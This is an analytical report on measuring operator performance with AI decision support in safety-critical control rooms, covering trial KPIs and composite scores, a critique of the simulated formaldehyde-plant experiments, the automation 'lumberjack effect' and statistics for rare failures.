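Outside transport and energy, *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) combines technical and human measures for an assistant for the operators of a particle detector at CERN. The technical KPIs include accuracy and the mean time to detect a problem. Operators would mark each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect in the alarm panel, and questionnaires would cover workload, time pressure, trust and satisfaction.

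These marks would give the developers feedback from daily work, but they are a risky measure of accuracy. An operator misled by a wrong suggestion will probably mark it as correct. Busy operators may also skip marking suggestions, so there would be the least data when load is highest. Experts could review a random sample of suggestions, including unmarked ones, without seeing the operators' answers.

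The proposals differ most in what they offer for judging a result:

| Proposal | What it measures | When | Help in judging the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4REALNET | AI performance, robustness, workload, trust and user experience | Two validation campaigns | 62 KPIs, with no targets in the project summary |
| Viebahn and colleagues | Use of GridOptions, workload and trust | After the tool entered the control room | A baseline for later releases |
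| NUREG-0711 | Plant state, crew tasks, awareness and workload | Late in design | Pass marks that the company sets and justifies |
| SESAR Joint Undertaking | Recognition of requests, workload and attention | During development | A target of 80% for recognition |
| SafeTeam | Aspects of human performance that an assistant may affect | When a company introduces an assistant | Advice on the expertise and time each metric needs |
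| *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* | AI accuracy, detection time, workload and trust | In the laboratory, before deployment | Operators' ratings and expert checks |

### A complete KPI for the storm

Time to a safe state after a critical alarm is a natural KPI for the storm, because the operator's job is to relieve the line before it disconnects. Suppose 12 operators each handle five storms without the AI and five comparable storms with it, for 60 runs in each condition. The AI gives wrong advice in one of each operator's five AI-assisted storms, or 12 runs in all.

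Before the trial, the company fixes all of the following details except the baselines, which come from the runs without the AI. A second measure guards against operators reaching a safe state quickly by taking dangerous risks.

| | Time to a safe state | Unsafe orders |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The current on a line exceeds its continuous limit | The operator orders an action |
| End point | All lines are within their limits and stay there for five minutes | The run ends |
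| Unit | Minutes, reported as the share of runs safe by minute 14 | Share of runs with at least one unsafe order |
| Source | The simulator's record of line currents | Command log, checked against a list that experts wrote beforehand |
| Baseline without AI | 42 of 60 runs (70%) | 3 of 60 runs (5%) |
| Target with AI | At least 85% | No more than 5% |

The recorded time starts at the overload itself, which normally sets off the alarm at once. If it started at the alarm, an AI that filtered alarms and delayed this one by two minutes would appear to make operators two minutes faster. The recorded time ends when the lines come back within their limits, and the next five minutes only confirm that they stay there.

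The switching takes six minutes, and its Last Time To Decide is minute 14. If the grid were safe by then, there would still be time for one more switching operation. To meet the target with this action, an operator must order it by minute 8.

Reporting a share also accounts for failed runs, which an average time to save the line leaves out. Suppose operators save the line in 57 of 60 runs without an assistant, taking 12 minutes on average, and in 48 of 60 runs with one, taking 10 minutes. The average is two minutes shorter with the assistant, but operators using it lost the line 12 times instead of three. The KPI counts each lost line as a run that wasn't safe by minute 14.

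The company should still record when the operator orders the switching, because the AI can't shorten the switching itself. If operators give the order at minute 6 instead of minute 9, decision time falls by a third, which a supplier might prefer to advertise, but the time to a safe state falls by only a fifth, from 15 minutes to 12.

Now suppose that with the AI, 54 of the 60 runs (90%) reach a safe state by minute 14, which beats the target. But operators give unsafe orders in nine runs (15%), eight of which are among the 12 runs with wrong advice. Only six runs miss the 14-minute limit, so at least three of the nine runs with unsafe orders reach a safe state in time, and the timing measure alone would count them as successes.

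The evidence that the AI increases unsafe orders is inconclusive. If the AI made no difference and the runs were independent, a gap at least as wide as nine against three would occur about 13% of the time. But the company still can't declare the assistant safe, because the rate in the trial was 15% and the target was no more than 5%. It should find out why operators followed the wrong advice, change the display or the training, and repeat the test with more cases of wrong advice.

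### Leading and lagging indicators

Lagging indicators count harm or near-harm after it has happened, such as lines lost in real storms. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a catalogue of human, machine and team metrics, includes the number of near mid-air collisions in simulated airspace. Leading indicators should warn of trouble earlier. In a control room, one could be the share of planted errors operators catch during training, or how often operators skip a required check.

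The same measure can serve both purposes. Time to a safe state describes what happened in a simulator run, but it may also predict how operators will cope with the next real storm. The company could test this by checking whether each crew's results from spring training predict late decisions in the autumn exercises, after allowing for experience and scenario difficulty.

Without such a check, a leading indicator may be only a number that is easy to collect. Trust ratings, for example, could rise just before an accident if operators had stopped checking the AI. Similarly, a fall in the number of recommendations that operators reject could mean either that the AI has improved or that operators have become less careful.

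### How a composite score can hide a dangerous loss

Managers often want one number for the whole system. A composite score converts each indicator to a common scale, multiplies it by a weight and adds the results:

composite = Σ(weight × score), with weights that add up to 1

Suppose the company adds two questionnaires to the storm trial, subtracts the NASA-TLX score from 100 so that higher is better, and weights all four indicators equally.

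| Indicator | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Runs safe by minute 14 | 70 | 90 |
| Runs without an unsafe order | 95 | 85 |
| 100 minus NASA-TLX score | 46 | 58 |
| Usability of the control system | 60 | 85 |
| Composite | 67.8 | 79.5 |

The composite rises by almost 12 points although unsafe orders have tripled. Part of the problem is that the scale shows the increase in unsafe orders from 5% to 15% as a fall from 95 to 85, which makes it look less serious, like a modest loss that a pleasant interface could offset.

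Giving safety more weight would lower the composite only if safety had more than about two-thirds of the total weight, because the other three indicators rise by 19 points on average while the safety indicator falls by 10. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and penalises low ones more heavily, also rises, from about 65 to 78.

The company can set a 5% limit on unsafe orders that the system must meet whatever its other scores, so that good results elsewhere can't compensate for them. A composite score could then help it choose between assistants that have all met the limit. A separate limit matters more as the number of indicators grows, because each one has less effect on the composite. In an equally weighted average of 62 KPIs, a fall from 100 to zero in any one of them would lower the total by only 1.6 points.

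## What have control-room experiments with AI support found?

Researchers in Turin and Dublin had 92 people deal with faults in a simulated chemical plant. A quarter of them had an AI that diagnosed faults and recommended responses. The experiment used nearly every kind of measure described so far: speed, control settings, harm to the plant, rated load, situation awareness, pulse, skin conductance and eye movements.

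The results are spread over several papers that analyse overlapping sets of participants, so faster responses reported in two of these papers count as one finding. The papers also contradict each other in places, and one is internally inconsistent.

### The plant and its faults

The design comes from *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024). The simulated plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air and has 80 alarms. Participants used three screens showing an overview of the plant, detailed diagrams of its sections, and a support panel with the alarm list. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and some were doctoral candidates or professors. They watched a five-minute video and had 30 to 45 minutes of training before the first fault.

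The researchers formed four groups of 23. Each group had one more kind of support than the group before it:

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | On paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

Comparing group 4 with group 3 isolates the effect of the AI.

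Each participant completed three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In scenario 1, the automatic pressure control of the methanol tank fails, and the operator has to set the flow of nitrogen into the tank manually. In scenario 2, the nitrogen supply fails. The operator must switch to a backup that takes time to start, and meanwhile slow the pump that draws methanol out of the tank. In scenario 3, a cooling fault occurs and many alarms go off. Nobody can repair this fault from the control room, so the operator has to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating until a colleague in the plant fixes the fault.

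All participants met the scenarios in this order. A difference between scenario 1 and scenario 3 could therefore come from difficulty, practice or tiredness.

### How the AI reached its advice

The AI had two parts, which Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, describe in detail. One is a dynamic influence diagram, a model of probabilities that experts built from the physical equations of the plant. It looks for readings that don't fit together. If the nitrogen control is on automatic but hardly any nitrogen is flowing, something has failed. The diagram then compares the possible actions by their expected utility:

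EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | evidence)

Here *h* is a possible fault, P is its probability given the readings, and U is the value of taking action *a* if *h* is the actual fault.

Suppose the readings indicate an 80% chance that the control has failed and a 20% chance that the supply has. Manual control causes no loss if the control has failed, but a loss of 100 units if the supply has, because no nitrogen arrives. Switching to the backup causes a loss of 10 units either way. The expected loss from manual control is therefore 20 units, so the AI would recommend the backup. If new readings raise the chance of a control fault to 95%, manual control becomes the better choice because its expected loss falls to 5 units.

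The diagram gives settings only as a range, such as 4 to 7 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour. The other part of the AI, a reinforcement learning program trained by trial and error on the simulator, picks an exact value, such as 5.6. If that value falls outside the range, the operator sees only the range. A box on the support panel shows the cause of the fault and a shortened procedure, and it can appear before any alarm sounds. The operator clicks to acknowledge the advice and then decides whether to carry out the steps.

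### Speed and accuracy

Participants with the AI took manual control much sooner in the two easier scenarios. The table gives average times since the start of the fault, for 21 people in each group:

| First switch to manual control | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 3, without AI | 276 seconds | 267 seconds | 190 seconds |
| Group 4, with AI | 107 seconds | 63 seconds | 117 seconds |
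| p-value | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | 0.15 |

The gain of about three minutes may partly reflect earlier warning rather than faster thinking. The experiment measured time from the start of the fault, and the AI could point out the fault before the first alarm, while participants without the AI were still waiting for one. An earlier alarm without any advice might have saved much of the same time. The experiment had no group that received only an early warning, so it can't separate the benefit of the diagnosis from that of the earlier notice.

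Response time also changes meaning between scenarios in *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the simulator logs of 87 participants. In scenarios 1 and 2, it runs until the operator makes the main correction, so shorter is better. In scenario 3, it runs until the operator's last action before the temperature spikes, so longer is better, and the paper calls it survival time. Average survival time was 680 seconds with the AI and 788 without it (p = 0.06), so if anything, people with the AI lost control of the reactor sooner.

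A longer survival time is a better result, but it is easy to misread as a slower response. Abbas and colleagues averaged each person's results over the scenarios and took the lower response time with the AI as a sign of quicker information processing. If their average includes the survival times, part of the apparent improvement is actually worse performance. Amazu and colleagues make a similar mistake when they compare the first two groups. They say that coloured alarms helped in scenario 3 "despite" higher response times, although by their own definition the higher times are part of the benefit.

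The accuracy measure has a similar problem. Both papers define accuracy as the squared difference between the operator's setting and the setting in the written procedure, so a larger number means a worse setting. Both report higher accuracy with the AI but don't state whether they reversed the scale. In the log analysis, the difference is significant only in scenario 2 (p = 0.001). The researchers also replaced six missing accuracy values with zeros, which would count as perfect settings if the values are squared errors.

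In the first two scenarios, the papers' "overall performance" measure adds little to this because it only sorts people by how quickly they cleared the low-pressure alarm. The fastest quarter count as optimal, the next quarter as good and the rest as poor. If the AI group does better on both speed and overall performance in these scenarios, both results reflect speed.

### What happened to the plant

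Abbas and colleagues report that the consequences for the plant were nearly the same with and without the AI. When the scenarios were analyzed separately in the log analysis, consequences were better with the AI in scenario 2 (p = 0.004), but not significantly different in scenario 1 (p = 1) or scenario 3 (p = 0.28).

The estimated chances of success show why an average over the scenarios hides this. Amazu and colleagues calculated them with two statistical models, a Bayesian network and a logistic regression:

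| Group | Scenario 1, network | Scenario 2, network | Scenario 3, network | Scenario 3, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: white alarms, paper | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 2: coloured alarms, paper | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| 3: coloured alarms, screen | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 4: coloured alarms, screen, AI | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

Almost everyone succeeded in scenario 1, so the AI had little room to improve results. Scenario 2 is therefore the main evidence that the AI protected the plant, and that evidence is weaker than it looks from the p-value alone. The researchers rank consequences from safe, through air leaking into the methanol tank, to shutdown and implosion. The AI group did better on this ranking, but the share of runs that ended in failure did not differ (p = 1). The AI may have prevented some of the milder harm without preventing shutdowns. The comparison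 between groups 3 and 4 also involved 34 tests. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving 0.0015. The gains in speed pass this threshold, but the gain in consequences doesn't.

In scenario 3, both models rank group 1 last but put the other three groups in opposite orders. In the network, the group with coloured alarms and paper procedures did best, followed by group 3 and then the AI group. The regression reverses that order, with the AI group first. Its ranking deserves less weight because it treats the group as a number from 1 to 4 with a single coefficient. Every added kind of support therefore has to push the result in the same direction, so the regression could hardly have shown that one of them did harm.

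The network's ranking is also uncertain. Among 21 people, the gap between 0.36 and 0.31 is a difference of one person. The researchers didn't test the larger gap between group 2 and the AI group, since they compared each group only with the one before it. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about 15% of the time.

In the hardest scenario, colouring the alarms had the clearest effect on failures. Group 2, which had coloured alarms, failed less often than group 1 (p = 0.034) and lasted longer (p = 0.002). A company with an uncoloured alarm list might therefore do well to colour it before buying an AI, although the result for failures comes from one of many tests and would not be significant after correcting for them.

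### Rated load and situation awareness

Abbas and colleagues report in their abstract that the AI decreased perceived workload. Average ratings were lower with the AI, but the difference in the overall NASA-TLX score was far from significant (p = 0.21 in one test and 0.59 in another). Of the six scales, only frustration was clearly lower with the AI (p = 0.02). If the AI had no effect and the scales were independent, at least one of the six would still have a p-value below 0.05 about a quarter of the time. The AI group's rated load went up during the alarm flood.

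The paper contradicts itself on situation awareness. The abstract and conclusion report that awareness increased with the AI, but the results section reports that it was lower on both questionnaires, and the discussion repeats this. The results are the better guide, although the two methods differ on how strong the drop was.

None of the ten questions on SART, a self-rating that people fill in after a run, showed a significant difference. The AI group scored significantly lower on SPAM, in which researchers ask questions during the run (p < 0.001). SPAM scores usually use response times, but here the researchers rated each spoken answer from 1 to 5.

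The two groups got different questions, however. Participants without the AI had to say which of two alarms needed checking first, and why, while those with the AI had to say what its message was about. Next, the group without the AI had to say why an alarm had gone off and what they intended to do, while the AI group had to say what the suggestion was and whether it was clear. The timing also differed. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, report that many participants got the first question around minute 6, but the AI group got it as early as minute 2 because the advice came earlier. A lower score at minute 2 might only mean that less had happened by then.

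The last question asked what would change in the system after the participant's actions, and why. It is more informative because its wording was the same for everyone. The AI group did significantly worse on this question too, which is the best evidence in the experiment that people who followed the AI's steps understood less of what the steps would do. The scorers could still tell who had the AI, so the result would be more convincing if someone who didn't know each participant's group had scored the recordings.

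Within the AI group, people who kept closer to the AI's recommended settings had higher SPAM scores. Abbas and colleagues interpret larger deviations from those settings as a sign of reduced awareness. But two of the three questions in this group were about the AI's advice. People who read the advice carefully were bound to answer those questions better, so the correlation doesn't show that they knew more about the plant.

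### Pupils, pulse and skin

*Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 people who had the AI with 20 who didn't. The researchers analysed pupil, pulse and temperature data using an analysis of covariance, which compares groups after allowing for each person's baseline.

| Signal | Difference between groups | Difference between scenarios |
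|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | p = 0.003, smaller with AI | p = 0.768 |
| Pulse | p = 0.148 | p = 0.021 |
| Skin temperature | p = 0.633 | p below 0.001 |
| Skin conductance | p = 0.29 to 0.47, by scenario | Not tested |

The researchers conclude from pupil size that the AI lowered cognitive load. But pupils were no wider in scenario 3, where most people failed, than in scenario 1, where almost everyone succeeded, and a measure of load should have differed between the two. The researchers interpret the lack of a scenario effect as a sign that the AI helped equally at every level of difficulty. It could just as well mean that pupil size in this experiment reflected something other than load.

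Light could explain the pupil results in the paper by Abbas and colleagues. Eye-tracking maps show that people with the AI spent more time looking at the suggestion box, while people without it spent more time looking at the procedures. If one part of the screen was brighter, pupil size would differ between the groups regardless of load. The baseline is also doubtful because it runs from the start of the scenario to the first critical alarm, and the AI was already giving advice before that alarm.

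The size of the effect also needs correcting. The published averages, which the paper calls adjusted, differ by 0.2 to 0.3 millimetres. The statistical table implies much less. With 91 readings split about evenly between the groups, its group effect of 0.221 (a sum of squares) corresponds to a difference of roughly

√(0.221 × (1/45 + 1/46)) = 0.10 millimetres.

The same check on heart rate gives a difference of about 1.6 beats a minute between the groups, whereas the published averages differ by 7 to 9. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the AI group's lower heart rate may mean less stress, but the averages apparently include differences from before the first alarm, which seem to account for most of the gap.

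Another problem is that the 91 pupil readings come from at most 41 people. The researchers apparently treated each person's three scenarios as if three different people had done them. The analysis has 84 residual degrees of freedom, a count of how much independent information is left for estimating chance variation. With 41 people in two groups, this comparison should have about 38.

This matters more when each person's readings are more similar after the baseline correction. If they correlate at 0.5, the 91 readings are equivalent to about 57 independent ones, and the p-value rises from 0.003 to about 0.02. If they are nearly identical, it rises to about 0.05. The pupil difference of a tenth of a millimetre might therefore remain significant in a correct analysis, but the result would be borderline.

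The scenario effects are also hard to interpret. Mietkiewicz and colleagues say that greater complexity raised the pulse, yet in both groups the average pulse was highest in scenario 1, the easiest. Skin temperature climbed steadily from one scenario to the next, but everyone did the scenarios in the same order, so the rise may only reflect how long people had been wearing the watch. Skin temperature also tracked elapsed time in the flight study by Xu and colleagues.

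### Which log data predicted a correct response

Amazu and colleagues also asked whether the plant's logs could predict who would handle an alarm correctly. They trained and tested a Bayesian network on 1,000 random splits of the data. It classified 89.5% of runs correctly and identified 78% of the failures.

Most of that accuracy comes from knowing which scenario the person was in. Based on the success rates above, predicting failure in scenario 3 and success in the other two would be right about 82% of the time. Adding both the log data and the type of support raises accuracy by about seven percentage points.

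The researchers ranked the predictors by mutual information, which expresses how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

| Predictor | Mutual information with failure |
|---|---|
| Number of alarms | 0.26 |
| Scenario | 0.20 |
| Alarms acknowledged | 0.08 |
| Plant diagrams opened | 0.05 |
| Response time | 0.04 |
| Type of support | 0.01 |
| Reaction time | None found |

The number of alarms ranks first among the predictors, but it partly measures the failure itself. In scenario 3, a run counts as failed when the reactor's highest temperature alarm goes off, and the count includes that alarm. The count also covers the whole run, so a supervisor would have it only when it was too late to help the operator. A useful predictor would have to use only data logged by, say, minute 5.

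Reaction time is last on the list, although the AI improved it more than any other measure. How soon people took manual control had no discernible connection with whether they failed. This largely explains why the AI made people much faster but barely changed the consequences. In scenario 1 even slow people succeeded, and in scenario 3 starting quickly didn't prevent the reactor from overheating later.

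When the researchers added questionnaires to the regression, SART and NASA-TLX became significant predictors and the number of alarms no longer was. People who rated their awareness lower and their load higher were more likely to have failed. But they gave these ratings after the run, when many would have known how it had gone. The SPAM score, which came from answers during the run, did not help predict failure.

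### How good is the 95.8% failure prediction?

Abbas and colleagues report that another model, a hidden Markov model, predicted failures in the alarm flood with 95.8% accuracy. This type of model represents a system as moving between a few unobserved states, each with its own typical readings. Every second, their model estimates the current state from plant readings, alarms and the operator's actions. They found that one of the model's three states appeared only in the runs of people who failed.

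The researchers matched the state to the failures after they knew how each run had ended, and they describe no test on people whose data the model had not been trained on. With three states and an automatic search for the best settings, one state may line up well with failure by luck. A fair test would leave one participant out of the training data at a time and test the model on that person, with the meaning of each state fixed in advance.

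The 95.8% accuracy also comes from a small sample. The paper gives the total as 47 participants but lists groups of 23 and 25, which make 48. The figure would fit 46 correct out of 48, or 23 out of 24. About two-thirds of the people in these two groups failed scenario 3, so always predicting failure would be right about 67% of the time. The model's inputs also include the plant readings, so its predictions may partly reflect that the reactor is getting hot. The researchers say it forecast failures well in advance but don't report how many minutes of warning it gave.

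They propose using such predictions to decide when the AI should offer to take over. CODA, the air traffic project whose software proposes handing over flights based on a controller's estimated state, depends on the same kind of forecast. The usefulness of both depends on how often the forecast is right early enough to act on, for people whose data wasn't used to develop it.

### Why the AI didn't rescue the hardest scenario

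Abbas and colleagues let the AI's control program run the reactor without a person and found that it steered the plant back towards normal. So people with the AI probably did worse in scenario 3 than the AI would have done alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in their pooled experiments.

The advice may have suited a machine better than a person. To hold the reactor temperature, the program kept raising and lowering the cooling setting in a wave. A program can make these changes every second, but a person has to read each new value, find the right control and type it in while dozens of alarms are going off, and by then the best value has changed. People's settings strayed further from the AI's in the alarm flood than in the easier scenarios. The researchers suggest building the human delay into the program, so that it recommends settings that still work when someone enters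 them late.

Observations reported by Amazu and colleagues suggest further reasons. Several participants didn't notice the AI's suggestion at first, and some skipped crucial steps while following it. Many preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they saw they had no time to work through one. Others tried to follow both, became confused when the two seemed to conflict, and gave up on the AI. In scenario 3, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the rest, but none managed to do so.

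Group 4 therefore contained people who followed the AI, people who ignored it and people who switched back and forth. Its average describes what happens when a company installs such an AI, but it understates how much the advice can help someone who follows it. Looking only at the followers would not solve this, since they may differ from the others in skill or experience. One participant ignored the AI and failed, but later gave it a higher trust rating than someone who had followed it did. Abbas and colleagues think this person believed that following the advice would have led to a better result.

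### Railways, air traffic and the power grid

AI support and other automation don't always reduce control-room operators' workload. In a Dutch rail simulation, automatic train operation raised the workload of traffic controllers. The automation may take over the drivers' work and leave the controllers to deal with whatever it can't handle. The formaldehyde experiment could not have shown work shifting from one person to another, because each participant worked alone.

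The US Navy's display trial tested professionals and included a comparison. TenneT's test of GridOptions also used professional operators but had no comparison without the tool. The test of an air traffic control display triggered by brain activity included a comparison, but its controllers were all students.

Neither these trials nor the formaldehyde experiment reports how people performed when the advice was wrong, which is the oldest worry about automation. In the formaldehyde experiment, the researchers planted no errors in the AI.

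### Does more automation make failures worse?

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch et al., 2014) combined 18 experiments in which people worked with more or less automation. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall. But people who had relied on more automation performed worse when it failed and had lower situation awareness. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. These harms were most likely when automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action.

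The AI in the formaldehyde plant tells the operator what to do, which puts it on the far side of that boundary. Operators using it worked faster in the easier scenarios but scored lower on the awareness questions, which fits the first half of the pattern. Mancuso (2025) cites Abbas and colleagues among the evidence for such a trade-off, in which less automation supports awareness but demands more mental effort. The experiment did not test the second half, because nobody had to cope with a broken AI. The low awareness scores are only a reason to expect trouble in that situation.

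Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the trade-off in realistic nuclear settings and did not find it (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect.

Part of the disagreement is about what a fair test requires. The theory is that operators come to rely on automation that helps with routine work, and so perform worse when it fails. If extra automation doesn't make routine work better or easier in a given plant, operators have no reason to rely on it, and its failure shouldn't hurt them more. A study that finds neither the benefit nor the harm therefore doesn't refute the theory. The result still matters to a company, because it suggests that the benefit found in the laboratory may not appear in a real control room either.

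The settings also differ in ways that could produce both results. In a typical laboratory task, one person watches one automated function and has little other information when it fails. A nuclear crew has several people, written procedures and many independent displays. If the automation stops or misleads one of them, a colleague or another instrument may reveal the problem. Professional operators also train for equipment failures and may treat failed automation as another familiar fault, while a student who learned the task an hour earlier has no such routine.

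Small samples are another possible explanation, because professional crews are scarce. A trial with ten crews, each working under both conditions, has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average change is at least as large as the standard deviation of the change across crews, so it could easily miss a moderate trade-off. Laboratory experiments, on the other hand, may exaggerate the harm, because they often make the automation fail suddenly and completely after a long run of perfect service, while operators at work meet partial failures.

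The formaldehyde plant would be a good place to separate these explanations, because scenario 2 already contains a realistic error. The AI mistakes the failed nitrogen supply for a failed control, then corrects itself about ten seconds later when the flow hasn't recovered. Researchers could prevent that correction, so that the AI keeps recommending manual control of a valve that no nitrogen is reaching. They could compare people who had used the AI in scenario 1 with people who had never had it. If the lumberjack effect holds here, the people who had used the AI should take longer to find the backup. Repeating the test with experienced operators, alone and in crews, would show whether skill or colleagues remove the difference.

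## Why is human performance hard to measure in safety-critical operations?

The dispute over automation failures has lasted partly because nobody has enough data to settle it. A well-run control room can go years without a serious failure, and the professionals whose errors researchers want to study are busy working shifts. Even in a large trial, different instruments give conflicting results, and the AI may change after the test.

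### What a clean record proves

Suppose the company in the storm example runs 60 storms with the AI, and the operators save the line every time. The true failure rate could still be as high as 5%. If operators fail with probability p in each storm, the chance of n storms without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

upper bound ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who report operations without complications use this rule when n is above 30.

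To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the company would need to run about 3,000 simulated storms without losing a line. At 20 minutes each, they would take 1,000 hours in the simulator. Each of 12 operators would face 250 storms and would know the right switching operation by heart long before the end. If the operators lost a single line, the company would need about 4,700 storms in total.

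The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, but five storms with the same operator are not. If an operator's results correlate at 0.2 from storm to storm, 60 runs by 12 operators provide about as much information as 33 independent runs (60 / (1 + 4 × 0.2)), and the bound rises from 5% to about 9%.

Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, warn against treating 3 as a reasonable limit on the number of future failures. The rule limits the underlying failure rate. If that rate were 5%, there would be about a 35% chance of more than three failures in the next 60 storms.

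Researchers can get more data from each run by counting small steps, such as reading a gauge or closing a valve. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) uses Korean records of this kind, which cover 165 training runs in simulators of digital nuclear control rooms, plus data on procedures from older analogue ones. Licensed operators made 189 errors in 31,962 opportunities.

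But the opportunities for error are spread very unevenly across tasks. Operators checked the state of an indicator 9,572 times and diagnosed a fault only 12 times. They made no errors in those 12 diagnoses, yet the exact 95% upper bound on the error rate is still 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or 22%. Diagnosis has the least data, and it is one of the main tasks that AI support takes on. The storm trial has the same weakness, because only 12 of its 60 runs with the AI contain wrong advice.

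### Using what is already known

A company usually has some evidence from before a trial, called a prior, and Bayesian statistics lets it combine the two. Suppose operators failed in 4 of 400 earlier storms with a similar assistant. Adding the trial's 60 storms, which had no failures, gives an estimated failure rate of 4/460, or 0.9%, with an upper limit of about 1.7%.

Without earlier evidence, analysts often choose one of several priors meant to be neutral. For the 12 diagnoses, Park and colleagues report an average estimate of 3.8% and an upper limit of 14.5%. A prior that treats every error rate as equally likely would give 7.1% and 21%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using real information partly because neutral priors can conflict in this way.

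It also warns that cautious bounds can lead to bad decisions. If operators without AI support are known to lose the line in 2% of such storms, a company that treats the new system's failure rate as 5% will reject it. Yet the trial had no failures in 60 storms, when operators without the AI would have had one or two.

Earlier evidence saves much testing, but someone has to show that it is relevant. The 400 earlier storms count in full only if operators fail about as often with the new assistant as with the old one, and that may be what the company wants to find out.

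### Near misses and simulated emergencies

Near misses are more common than accidents, so comparing their rates takes fewer runs. A company would need about 2,300 independent runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of showing that AI support halves failures from 2% to 1%. It would need about 200 to have the same chance of showing that AI support halves late decisions from 20% to 10%. Air traffic control already counts events less serious than accidents. Grzeszczuk and colleagues explain that two aircraft that come closer than the rules allow count as an incident even if they are never about to collide.

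Counting near misses in place of accidents assumes that near misses turn into accidents at a stable rate, and AI support can change that rate. Suppose a company has 100 late decisions a year without the AI, and 1 in 100 leads to a lost power line. With the AI it has only 40, but these happen when the operator has lost track of the grid, and 1 in 20 leads to a lost line. Late decisions have fallen by 60%, but lost lines have doubled from one a year to two. To catch such a change, the company can have experts review how close each near miss came to an accident and whether the causes have changed. These reviews take time, and the experts have to agree in their judgments.

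Simulated emergencies help estimate how often operators fail in events that rarely happen. If a severe storm comes twice a year and operators fail in 5% of simulated storms, the company can expect one failure every ten years, a rate that would take decades to measure from real storms. This estimate is reliable only if operators behave in the simulator as they do at work and the simulated storms resemble real ones. It also leaves out any emergency that nobody thought to simulate.

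### How many operators a trial needs

Even common outcomes are hard to compare with few people. For two separate groups, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations requires roughly

people per group = 16 / d²

A trial with two groups of 20 operators can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations takes 64 operators per group. If operators take 300 seconds on average to resolve an overload, with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, the smaller trial can reliably detect the effect of an AI only if it saves about 54 seconds or more. Detecting a saving of 30 seconds takes 128 operators in total, compared with the eight in TenneT's test of GridOptions.

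A small trial can also mislead when it finds a significant effect. If the AI really saves 30 seconds, a trial with two groups of 20 will find a significant difference only about a third of the time. The measured saving has to be at least 38 seconds to be significant, so every trial that finds a significant saving exaggerates it.

The easiest way to reduce the number of operators needed is to test each one both with and without the AI. The study then needs about 16 × (1 − ρ) / d² operators, where ρ is the correlation between an operator's results in the two conditions and d is the difference to be detected, in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations takes about 32 operators, instead of 128 with separate groups. With a correlation of 0.8, about 13 might be enough.

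When operators work both with and without the AI, what they learn in the first run can affect the second. Having half of them start with the AI balances ordinary practice, but it doesn't fully correct for lessons that carry over in only one direction. Suppose operators who start without the AI take 300 seconds, then 250 with it. Those who start with the AI take 270 seconds, then 260 without it, because they remember what it recommended. Averaged over both orders, the AI saves 20 seconds, but the first runs alone show a saving of 30. Researchers can reduce this carry-over with thorough practice beforehand and different faults in each run, but this requires more simulator time and more work to make the faults equally hard. Comparing only the first runs removes the carry-over, but then the trial again has two separate groups.

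### Can students stand in for professionals?

Full-scale simulators with licensed crews are expensive, and experts have to prepare every scenario. *Novices as models of expert operators* explains that the NRC and the University of Central Florida used students for common nuclear tasks because there were too few trained operators available to achieve adequate statistical power.

Park, Boring and colleagues (2022), in *A framework to collect human reliability analysis data for nuclear power plants*, compared 20 professional operators with 20 nuclear engineering students on Rancor, a simplified reactor simulator that runs on a laptop. The 2024 report by Park and colleagues adds results from a more complex program, the Compact Nuclear Simulator:

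| Simulator | Participants | Errors / opportunities | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rancor | Students | 78 / 8,307 | 0.94% |
| Rancor | Operators | 54 / 8,368 | 0.65% |
| Compact Nuclear Simulator | Students | 86 / 9,048 | 0.95% |
| Compact Nuclear Simulator | Operators | 28 / 9,360 | 0.30% |
| Full-scale | Operators | 189 / 31,962 | 0.59% |

Students made about 1.5 times as many errors per opportunity as operators on Rancor, but 3.2 times as many on the more complex Compact Nuclear Simulator. This difference is a problem for the researchers' long-term plan to estimate operators' performance in a full-scale simulator from student data and the gaps between groups and simulators. Using the Rancor gap to predict operators' error rate on the Compact Nuclear Simulator would give 0.65%, more than twice the actual rate.

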